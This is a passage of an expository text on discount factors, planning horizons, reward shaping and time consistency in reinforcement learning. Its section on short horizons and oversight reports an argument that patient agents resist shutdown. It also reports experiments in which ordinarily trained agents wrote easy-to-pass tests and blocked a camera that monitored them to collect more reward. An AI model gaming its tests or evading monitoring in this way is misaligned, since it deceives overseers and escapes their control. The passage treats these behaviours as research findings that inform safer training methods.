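With discounting, going to the goal costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴ and staying costs 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 these come to 11.43 and 10, so the agent stays at 0 forever. Setting the two costs equal, multiplying both by 1 − γ and simplifying gives

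5γ⁴ = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³

The solution is γ ≈ 0.916. Below it the agent never reaches the goal, and above it the agent goes there directly.

The goal is only five steps away, and at γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is ten steps. Nor is the agent unable to take the goal into account. If it starts in state 2, it walks to the goal, though from state 1 it turns back. The trouble is that discounting turns an unlimited cost into a cost of 10, which is less than the trip. Without a discount, the trip pays for itself only after 15 steps, when the agent that stayed behind has also spent 15. So the horizon has to cover roughly the time a choice takes to pay off, which can be much longer than the time it takes to reach the goal. (At the switching point the effective horizon is about 12 steps.)

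Georgiev and colleagues prove that in any problem of this kind where the agent can either reach the goal or go round in circles, some choice of costs and discount factor makes circling optimal. They recommend that robot designers use costs that measure something real, such as time or energy, and let the costs stop at the goal, so that the sum is finite without a discount. This is good advice for tasks that end, but it doesn't help with a factory agent that is supposed to work indefinitely.

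They acknowledge a more optimistic reading, that a careful choice of discount factor avoids the problem. In their example, any γ above 0.916 does.

### Preferences that switch back

In the examples so far, the agent's choice changes only once as γ rises, from the short-sighted option to the far-sighted one. In such cases, a designer could raise γ until the behaviour looks right and trust that raising it further would do no harm. This approach works in only one of the two small problems that Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) compare in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*.

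In the one where it works, the agent can turn left and receive 10 at once, or turn right and receive 200 four steps later. Right is worth 200γ⁴, which exceeds 10 when γ is above 0.473. (Samiei and colleagues put the change at 0.5, having calculated the values at intervals of 0.1.)

In the other problem, left again pays 10 at once. Right pays nothing at first, then 50, and then −50. Its value is

50γ − 50γ²

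which exceeds 10 only when γ is between 0.276 and 0.724. An agent with a low γ goes left because the 50 is too far away to matter. With a γ in the middle, the agent goes right, because the gain counts for much more than the loss one step after it. With a high γ the loss nearly cancels the gain, and the agent goes left again. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore makes the agent's total worse, cutting it from 10 to 0.

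There is no limit to how many times the better policy can change as γ varies. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount*, prove that for any even number of chosen values of γ, there is a problem with just two policies in which the better policy changes at exactly those values. One policy receives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The other receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … on successive steps, so its value is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. They choose these rewards so that the polynomial crosses 1 at exactly the chosen values of γ.

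The values of γ at which the agent's choice switches can be close to 1 even in a very short problem. Payments of 0.109, 1.89 and −1 have a discounted value above 1 exactly when γ is between 0.9 and 0.99. At γ = 0.98 the effective horizon is 50 steps, yet the agent still makes the wrong choice about a run of three. It loses only 0.001, because the payments add up to 0.999 instead of 1. When a run is short and γ is close to 1, discounting barely changes its value, so the agent can only go wrong when the totals are nearly equal. This limit doesn't apply to endless runs, where the agent that refuses to wait for an income of 3 loses 2 per step forever.

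### Setting γ close to 1

One could object that the designer in each of these examples should have chosen a higher γ. A high enough γ always exists for a known problem with finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik explain why, building on work that David Blackwell published in 1962. If a policy depends only on the present state, its value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two such policies are either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies of this kind, their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The policies that are best from that point on also earn the highest long-run average.

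However, the threshold depends on the length of the wait, as the opening example shows, and on the utilities. Suppose the agent has to wait only 10 steps, but for an income of 1.01 instead of 3. It waits only if γ¹⁰ exceeds 1/1.01, so γ must be above 0.999. That means an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps for a delay of 10.

Probabilities can matter even more. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) construct a family of problems. In one of them, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or make an attempt for a reward of −1. The attempt succeeds if the agent gets through five stages in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance, and any failure sends it back to the start. Success brings a reward of 1 per step forever. The chance of success is 1 in 100,000, so the agent should try only if that endless reward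 is worth about 100,000, which requires γ to be above about 0.99999. This problem has six states, like the one with the unreached goal, where 0.916 was enough. Adding another stage makes the necessary horizon ten times as long.

A designer who knows the problem could look for a γ that is guaranteed to be high enough without first finding the best policy. The guarantee of Grand-Clément and Petrik is extremely cautious. For the six-state problem with the goal, their formula requires a γ within 10⁻⁶⁸ of 1, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot distinguish from 1. Allamigeon and colleagues found a much better one by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. When utilities are whole numbers, their result and a classical bound on the roots of polynomials together guarantee that an effective horizon of

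2 + 2·W·Mⁿ⁻¹·C

steps is enough. Here n is the number of states, W is the largest utility in absolute value, M is the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 things, rounding down. C is 35 when there are six states. For the problem with the goal, W is 6 and M is 1, so a horizon of 422 steps is safe, compared with the 12 that are really needed. For the problem with five stages, W is 1 and M is 10, and the guarantee rises to about 7 million steps, compared with the necessary 100,000.

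People often use reinforcement learning because they don't know the transition probabilities. Without those, they cannot calculate such a guarantee, so they usually try several values of γ. Samiei and colleagues did this in simulated grids. When an agent had to collect 40 rewards from two clusters, an effective horizon of about 16 steps worked best if the clusters were tight and about 32 if they were spread out. In a grid divided into four rooms, where a large reward disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. Horizons of 256 steps or more and no discount at all did substantially worse there, even though success was measured by undiscounted total reward. A high γ can make learning harder, so the value that performs best in training may not be the one that best expresses the goal.

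Trying out values of γ also works only for situations that the trials include. Suppose the agent meets waits of up to 100 steps in training, and the designer settles on γ = 0.99. The agent passes every test because it accepts any wait of up to 109 steps for an income of 3. If it later meets a wait of 200 steps, it will take the income of 1 and keep it forever.

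## Why designers choose a shorter horizon than the goal has

A discount factor can be part of the goal, where it determines how much later utility counts, or a setting of the method an agent uses to plan or learn. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish these roles in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They evaluate a policy with the goal's discount factor, γ_goal, and let the agent compute the policy with a possibly lower one, γ_plan.

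A designer who cares about the next 1,000 steps may have γ_goal = 0.999 but make the agent plan with γ_plan = 0.99. The agent will then sometimes act as if the goal had a shorter horizon than it does. Designers accept this partly because planning over a long horizon takes more computation, and partly because an agent with little data can serve a long-term goal better by planning less far ahead.

### Computing time and data

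Value iteration is the usual name for the method of repeated passes that gave the values of the working and broken machine earlier. Each pass is sure to remove only 1% of the largest error at γ = 0.99, and only 0.1% at γ = 0.999. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) gives a number of passes that guarantees a policy within ε of the best:

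ln((1 − γ)·ε / s) / ln γ, rounded up

where s is the gap between the highest and lowest values after the first pass. If s is 1 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 688 passes for γ = 0.99 and 9,206 for γ = 0.999. A horizon ten times as long takes about 13 times as many passes.

Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, show that some problems really do need a number of passes proportional to 1/(1 − γ) times its logarithm, so the guarantee is not just cautious. Suppose an agent can take 99 at once or 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the endless income is worth 100, slightly more than the immediate payment. After k passes of value iteration from an initial guess of 0, the income's estimated value is 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ), which first exceeds 99 on the 459th pass. Until then, the algorithm picks the wrong option. With γ = 0.999 and an immediate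 payment of 999, finding the right option takes 6,905 passes.

Other methods depend less on γ. Littman and colleagues point out that a computer can also solve an MDP as a linear program. The upper bound on the running time then depends on γ only through the number of digits needed to write it, and 0.999 has one more digit than 0.99.

The need for data is harder to avoid. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, consider an agent that knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It tries every action in every state n times, treats the frequencies it observes as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for the resulting model. To get within ε of the best policy with high probability, it needs a total number of samples proportional to

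S·A / ((1 − γ)³·ε²)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. (There is also a factor that grows slowly with S·A and with the confidence the designer wants.) For the same ε, moving from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999 raises 1/(1 − γ)³ from a million to a billion.

Azar and Munos had already derived this cubic growth in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012) and argued that no method could avoid it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still credits the lower limit to a 2013 paper by Azar and colleagues. Zurek and Chen report gaps in that paper's proof and give a new proof for agents that decide in advance how often to sample each action.

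A small example shows where the cube comes from. A machine earns 1 per step until it breaks for good, which happens with probability p at each step. Its value is

V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, V is about 50. The agent estimates p by watching a working machine for n steps. The estimate is typically off by about √(p/n), and a small error in p produces an error about V² times as large in V. The agent has to watch for around 62,000 steps to estimate V to within about 1.

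With γ = 0.999 and p = 0.001, the same accuracy takes around 62 million steps. V is now ten times as large, so a given error in p changes V by a hundred times as much. The agent's error in estimating p is smaller only by a factor of √10, so the error in V is about 32 times as large for the same n. Getting back to the earlier accuracy takes 32², or about 1,000, times as many observations.

The comparison somewhat overstates how many more samples a longer horizon requires. If the agent looks ten times as far ahead, the totals are also about ten times as large. A designer who tolerates the same loss per step can therefore let ε grow tenfold, and needs only ten times as many samples. The cubic growth is also a worst case. If the machine's chance of breaking stays at 0.01, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the necessary observations by a factor of about 11, because few machines last long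 enough for the extra horizon to matter.

### Better policies from a shorter horizon

Real agents often have far less data than such guarantees require. For a problem with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99, Zurek and Chen's formula gives about 12 billion samples of each action in each state to guarantee an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence. Jiang and colleagues studied problems of this size in which the agent had seen between 50 and 500 steps in total.

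Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 such problems at random. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, and the average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The agent received 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random moves and estimated both the rewards and the transition probabilities from them. It then computed the best policy for its estimated model at each of eleven values of γ_plan, from 0 to 0.99. The researchers scored each policy in the true problem with γ_goal = 0.99, and repeated the procedure with 1,000 data sets for each combination of problem and amount of data.

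On average, the best γ_plan was between 0.4 and 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of roughly two to three steps, although the goal had a horizon of 100. The best value rose as the agent got more data, both on average and in almost every individual problem.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a method fits accidents in the data as if they were real patterns. If the agent has tried an action twice and reached a good state both times, its model gives that outcome a probability of 1. An agent with a long horizon makes elaborate plans that depend on such accidents. An agent with γ_plan = 0 ignores where its actions lead, so errors in the transition probabilities cannot affect its choices.

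They make this precise by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, provided no two actions tie. The number never falls as γ rises. In a problem with ten states and two actions, it is at least 2⁸ = 256 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies when γ is close to 1. A high γ_plan therefore means choosing among more policies using the same small data set, which makes it easier to fit noise, as with a more flexible curve in statistics.

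If N is the number of candidates and R the largest reward, the loss from planning with an estimated model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

R·(γ_goal − γ_plan) / ((1 − γ_goal)(1 − γ_plan)) + 2R/(1 − γ_plan)² · √(ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / 2n)

The first part is the loss from short-sighted planning, which disappears when γ_plan equals γ_goal. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ_plan and shrinks as the number of samples n increases. With R = 1 and γ_goal = 0.99, lowering γ_plan from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first part from 0 to 90 but cuts the second part's multiplier, 2R/(1 − γ_plan)², from 20,000 to 200.

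The formula is much more useful for explaining the effect than for choosing γ_plan. Its upper limit on the loss is often above 100, the most any policy in such a problem can lose, so it often guarantees nothing. According to *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this limit is lowest at γ_plan = 0 when there are fewer than 50,000 samples, whereas intermediate values work best in experiments.

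Jiang and colleagues had more success with cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, computed policies from two with each candidate γ_plan, and scored these policies with γ_goal in a model estimated from the third. The selected values did nearly as well as the best fixed value at every amount of data, while none of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 was best throughout. Prior knowledge can also take the place of data. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best planning horizon grew when the agent started with better information about the transitions.

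A shorter horizon can also help when the model is perfect but the agent has time to simulate only some of the possible futures. Jiang and colleagues tested this in RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

We cannot conclude from the random problems that a horizon of three steps is usually enough, because each action in them can lead to half of the states, so the effects of a choice soon fade. In the last section's choice between an income of 1 now and an income of 3 later, an agent with γ_plan = 0.6 will not wait more than two steps for the larger income, however much data it has. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of the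 rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

### Experiments with long runs

A longer horizon helped in a task from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025). A genetic algorithm searches for a hidden string of n bits, and an agent controls how many candidate strings the algorithm creates in each round. The goal is to find the string with as few evaluations as possible, and late evaluations count as much as early ones, so γ_goal is effectively 1. The agent can practise on as many simulated searches as computing resources allow.

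The first agents learned to predict the value of each action with a neural network. With γ_plan = 0.99, they matched a policy from mathematical theory for strings of 50 bits, where a run lasts about 67 steps. For 100 bits, where a run lasts about 150 steps, they did 8% worse than the theoretical policy. The effective horizon of 100 steps no longer covered the run. Here are the average numbers of evaluations per bit for 300 bits, where lower is better:

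| γ_plan | Plain rewards | Shifted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 |

The theoretical policy needs 6.28, and the best possible policy needs 5.75. With plain rewards, agents beat the theoretical policy only when they discounted very little or not at all. The last column shows results after Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward, which makes untried actions look better, so the agent explores more. With this change, the agent did best at γ_plan = 0.99.

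Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the shift makes learning unstable at high discount factors, since a constant shift b changes values by b/(1 − γ). If so, the network updates should have exploded, but they did not. Alternatively, the shift may alter the goal. Runs in this task vary in length, so a penalty per step favours policies that take fewer steps, even if they use more evaluations in each. The penalty has the most effect when the agent does not discount it.

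Lengthening the horizon did not help a second learning method, proximal policy optimization, which adjusts the policy directly. With plain rewards and 300 bits, it needed about 8.5 evaluations per bit whether the discount factor was 0.99 or 1. It learns from the totals of whole runs, and those totals varied far more between runs without a discount. So the best γ_plan depends on the learning method as well as the goal and the data.

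An agent can also reach distant goals by chaining short plans. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, trained simulated agents to cross mazes and stack cubes, with no reward for partial progress. They built on contrastive reinforcement learning, which teaches a network to recognise which states tend to follow which. Training pairs each state with one that comes, on average, about 1/(1 − γ) steps later in the same run, so γ controls how far ahead the network learns to recognise these connections.

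Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 or 0.999 left this method with low success rates on long tasks. Park and colleagues suggest that a higher γ may make it harder for the network to tell near states from distant ones. They did much better by keeping γ at 0.99 and having the agent plan a series of waypoints. Of the six methods they compared, only theirs succeeded at building every tower of three to five cubes with a gripper. The number of waypoints had to change with the remaining distance, because agents with a fixed number made little progress on a tower of eight cubes.

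### Foresight in the state values

A designer can even cut the agent's horizon to a single step if the numbers it maximises already take the future into account, as the discounted values of the cells did in the grid. The optimal value function V* gives each state the expected discounted sum that the best policy earns from there. The best action a in state s is the one with the highest

r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′)

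where r is the reward. If rewards depend only on the present state, r is the same for every action and the agent simply heads for the highest expected V*. V* is then a utility on states that produces far-sighted behaviour in an agent that looks one step ahead, provided that a discounted sum expresses the goal in the first place.

Take three states, A, B and C. In A the agent can stay and earn 1, or move to B and earn nothing. From B it can move on to C or back to A, again earning nothing. In C it earns 3 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are

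V*(C) = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

V*(B) = 0.9 × 30 = 27

V*(A) = 0.9 × 27 = 24.3

An agent in A that looks only at immediate rewards stays there and earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that uses V* compares 1 + 0.9 × 24.3 = 22.87 for staying with 0.9 × 27 = 24.3 for moving, so it moves toward C.

Designers often prefer to keep the original rewards and add a bonus for progress, but this can backfire. If the agent receives 10 whenever it arrives in B, the best policy is to walk back and forth between A and B forever, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.81) = 52.6. Going on to C is worth 10 + 24.3 = 34.3.

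Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell solved this problem in 1999 with potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), which is an estimate of how promising it is, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains when it enters a promising state and pays when it leaves. As lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain for the undiscounted case, the additions must sum to zero over any cycle, so that the agent cannot profit from going in circles.

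Over an endless run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This requires the potentials to be bounded and, if runs can end, the end to have a potential of 0. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. For the same reason, shaping cannot express any goal that the original rewards could not. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* report that, under certain assumptions about the transitions, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

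The next table shows the rewards in the three-state example after shaping with three different sets of potentials for A, B and C.

| Move | Original | Φ = 24.3, 27, 30 | Φ = 0, 5, 10 | Φ = 0, −5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | −1.43 | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −5.13 | −5 | 5 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Stay in C | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The first set of potentials is V* itself. Every correct move then earns 0 and every mistake earns a negative reward immediately, so the agent can choose correctly from immediate rewards alone. The rough guess of 0, 5 and 10 also works. Moving from A to B earns 4.5 immediately, while staying earns only 1.

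With the last set, an agent that looks only at immediate rewards stays in A, because moving to B now gives a reward of −4.5. An agent that adds up the discounted rewards of the whole run with γ = 0.9 still goes to C, which is worth −4.5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 30 = 24.3 as before. The guarantee therefore holds only for agents that plan with the discount factor in F. The potentials do not cancel for an agent with a shorter horizon, so shaping can make it act as if it looked further ahead, but bad potentials can also lead it to worse choices.

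Wiewiora (2011) proves that, for several learning methods, an agent that starts with action values based on Φ makes the same updates as one that receives the extra rewards from shaping. A good starting guess at the values also speeds up value iteration. At γ = 0.99, cutting the largest error to 0.1 takes 688 passes from a guess off by 100, but 230 from one off by 1.

### Where good values come from

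V* is the solution to the planning problem, so a designer who could write it down would have little need for an agent that plans. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designs rewards that speed up learning, but in his first method, an expert who already has the optimal policy and its value function designs the rewards. This makes sense for teaching a known task to a new learner, but for a new task, somebody has to find the values first. Devidze also develops a method in which the agent designs its own rewards as it learns.

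A common compromise is to combine a short plan with learned, approximate values. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the discounted rewards of the next few steps to a learned estimate of all later rewards. In one simulated task, planning 5 steps ahead did substantially better than planning 1 step ahead, while 5 and 9 steps eventually did equally well. A single step would be enough if the learned values were perfect. Extra steps help because the agent relies less on estimates for the states it will reach next.

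A general measure of progress can sometimes substitute for exact values. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, study agents that can give up some reward to make observations before committing to a final action. An agent with a short horizon may skip these observations because their benefit comes later. To address this, they add the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty to the utility of each observation. In a version of the Tileworld on an eight-by-eight grid, agents with this addition succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for agents that planned equally far ahead on rewards alone.

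This addition closely resembles potential-based shaping, with the agent's certainty as the potential. But the agent keeps the reward it has earned for certainty when the run ends, so the potentials don't fully cancel and the goal shifts slightly towards being certain for its own sake. In a test problem where the penalty for a wrong answer was no larger than the reward for a right one, the agents gathered more information than it was worth.

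### Short horizons and oversight

Some designers want a short horizon for safety. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that, under fairly mild conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether people shut it down. An agent with a long horizon also has more room to earn reward in ways that its designers did not intend and that take several steps to prepare.

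Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method meant to prevent such plans. The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its current step, and training gives that step no credit or blame for what happens later. An overseer supplies the foresight by approving of each action to the extent that it seems likely to turn out well. This approval plays the role of V* in the three-state example, but it is a judgement made in advance rather than a calculation.

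In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program, and earned a reward if the program passed the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose more than its programs improved. Under MONA, another model judged the tests when they were written, and whether the program later passed them did not affect the reward for writing them. The model then passed its own tests less often but wrote correct programs more often.

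In another experiment, an agent in a grid was supposed to push a single box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in others and collect more reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. Blocking the camera earned no immediate reward, only the chance to collect more later, and the overseer had no reason to approve of it.

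The same restriction rules out good plans that the overseer does not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect MONA agents to do worse than ordinary agents on tasks that depend on such plans. If a strange opening move in a board game wins forty moves later, an ordinary agent can discover this by playing many games. A MONA agent will learn the move only if the overseer already thinks it is good.

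## Discounting and plans that change over time

An agent that plans many steps ahead usually carries out the first step and then plans again. Its preferences are time consistent if the plan it ranks highest now still ranks highest later, provided nothing unexpected has happened. An inconsistent agent changes its plan merely because time has passed. Turning back at a blocked road doesn't make an agent inconsistent, because a complete plan covers that possibility.

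A constant discount factor never makes an agent change its plans merely because time has passed. Many other ways of weighting the future do, and so does pursuing two goals with different discount factors.

### Dates and delays

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguishes weighting a future pleasure by its calendar date from weighting it by how far away it is. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or may care little about it because the date is a long way off. A weight that depends on the delay changes as the day approaches, which can reverse his preference between two rewards, while a weight that depends only on the calendar date stays the same.

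Suppose an agent multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + delay) and can choose either a reward of 10 at step 10 or a reward of 15 at step 12. The table shows what the two rewards are worth at three moments, with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 for comparison.

| Judged at | 10, weight 1/(1 + delay) | 15, weight 1/(1 + delay) | 10, γ = 0.9 | 15, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 3.49 | 4.24 |
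| Step 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| Step 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 12.15 |

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 10 at step 10 or wait for a reward of 15 at step 12. If it multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + d), then at step 0 it plans to wait for the 15. At step 7 it is indifferent, and after that it prefers the 10. If it instead discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, the 15 is worth 1.215 times as much as the 10 whenever the agent compares them, so its plan doesn't change.

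Such reversals can cost the agent money. If it is due to receive the 10, it will pay a little at step 0 to swap it for the 15. At step 10 it will pay again to swap back, so it will have made two payments and still receive only the 10.

Strotz asked which delay-based weights avoid reversals. His consumer has a fixed stock of goods to use up over time. In the best plan, a little extra consumption has the same weighted value at every date, since otherwise the consumer could gain by moving some from one date to another. The plan therefore depends on how much the dates count relative to each other. In 1956, the years 1957 and 1958 are one and two years away. In 1957, they are zero and one year away. If d₀, d₁, d₂, … are the weights for each delay, the plan made in 1956 survives only if

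d₂/d₁ = d₁/d₀

The same argument applies to every later pair of years, so each weight must equal the previous one multiplied by the same discount factor γ.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the weights to depend on the agent's age as well. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

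d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

An agent's plans stay consistent over time if the weights it uses at different times are proportional over the future they share, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which plan is best. Proportional weights are also necessary to guarantee this consistency. For example, two future dates might have weights in the ratio 10 to 9 today and 10 to 7 tomorrow. An agent choosing between a reward of 8 at the earlier date and 10 at the later one then prefers the later reward by 90 to 80 today, but the earlier one by 80 to 70 tomorrow.

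Weights other than powers of γ can meet this condition if they depend on the step number rather than on how far away the step is. Suppose step t has weight 1/(1 + t) no matter when the agent makes the comparison. The agent then always prefers the 15 at step 12 to the 10 at step 10. But it becomes more patient with age. At step 0 it would rather have 10 at once than 15 two steps later, while at step 100 it would wait for the 15.

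Such an agent violates time invariance, which requires that someone who today prefers a reward in n days to another in m days will have the same preference between rewards at those delays on any later day. As Schwarz explains, consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, the condition from Koopmans's theorem. Schwarz finds consistency somewhat appealing but sees no appeal in stationarity. Anyone who therefore keeps consistency and rejects stationarity has to give up time invariance.

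Time consistency and stationarity also differ in people's actual choices. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) asked subjects to choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones on different occasions. At least half were time consistent, but only three quarters of those subjects made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. So someone's choices on a single day are a poor guide to whether they will later abandon a plan.

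### A planning window that moves

An agent that gives equal weight to every step up to step 100 and none to later steps is time consistent, because the weight on each step never changes. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is time inconsistent, because a reward just beyond its window has no weight now and full weight one step later.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent keeps postponing its plan and never receives any reward. At step n, the agent can take a single reward of n/(n + 1) or wait, so the available rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Its window covers the present step and the next. At step 1 it sees 1/2 now and 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to take the 2/3. At step 2 it sees 2/3 now and 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again, and it does the same at every later step. A window of 100 steps has the same result, because the largest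 reward in the window is always at the last step.

With γ = 0.9, the first four rewards are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832 at the start. The agent plans to take the third and does so when it gets there, because 0.75 now is better than 0.8 one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An agent with a fixed limit at step 100 also gets a reward, at the last possible step.

Programs that play games often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so their window moves forward as they play. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious problems, because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting. They also prove that small inconsistencies can reduce an agent's total reward only by a limited amount. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent discounts at γ = 0.9 but ignores everything beyond a moving window. With a window of 100 steps, replanning can reduce its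 total reward, judged by its original weights, by at most about 0.0005 of a possible 10. With a window of 10 steps, the bound is too large to guarantee much, at about 4.5 of a possible 6.5.

### An unknown risk of ending

Weights of the form 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k is a positive number, are called hyperbolic. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019), many experiments suggest that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way. For example, many people would take $1 million now over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365.

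In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that such weights can come from uncertainty about risk. If a run has a known, constant hazard λ of ending per unit of time, it lasts until time t with probability e^(−λt), which amounts to a constant discount factor. Now suppose the agent doesn't know λ and has an exponential prior with mean k, so that low hazards are more likely than high ones. To find the chance that the run lasts until t, it averages over all possible hazards:

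∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly. If the hazard is high, the run will probably end soon, so the distant future matters mainly if the hazard is low.

This might seem to make the reversal between 10 and 15 rational, but it doesn't. An agent that has survived until step s has evidence that the hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, its chance of lasting until t is now

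(1 + ks)/(1 + kt)

The numerator is the same for every future t, so the new weights are proportional to the old ones, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. With k = 1, the agent at step 10 gives step 12 a weight of 11/13, or 0.85, so the 15 is worth 12.7, which is still more than the 10. The preference would reverse only if the agent went back to its original prior at every step, ignoring the evidence from having survived.

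This mistake is easy to build into a learning agent. Fedus and colleagues approximate hyperbolic weights by training a network to predict values for many discount factors at once and then averaging them. If the hazard stays the same throughout the run, an agent that keeps using the same average will be inconsistent. It should give more weight to the higher discount factors the longer it survives.

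Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that an agent that updates on its survival is time consistent exactly when its pure time preference has a constant rate, whatever the hazard. The hazard can be the chance of death or the chance that someone breaks a promise. Suppose one in five promises is worthless and the agent has no pure time preference. It prefers 100 now to a promised 110 next year, which has an expected value of only 88. But it prefers 110 in eleven years to 100 in ten, because both depend on the same promise and have expected values of 88 and 80. If the 100 is on offer ten years later, the agent learns that the promise was good, so it still waits for the 110.

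Sozou's model therefore cannot explain why people abandon their plans. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, discuss a choice between seven hours of work on a tax return on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February most people would probably choose the earlier date, but as it approaches they are tempted to put the work off. Sozou's model predicts the opposite. If the task hasn't gone away by the end of March, it is less likely to disappear between 1 and 15 April than it seemed in February, so there is even less reason to delay.

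Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that plans can change because the timing of a reward is uncertain. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen at hour 5, while the blackberries are worth 14 and should ripen at hour 10. Other birds take the fruit at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and each bush has a 5% chance of ripening early in any given hour. At the start, the raspberries are worth 6.5 and the blackberries 7.0. If neither has ripened just before hour 5, the bird should switch to the raspberries, which are then worth 10. The blackberries are worth only 9.3, because some of their chances to ripen early have passed.

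This reversal is consistent, since the bird has learned that the fruit did not ripen early. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges that suit such situations but mislead them when the timing is different. An observer who sees only the switch can't tell whether it came from new information or a misleading urge.

### The procrastinator

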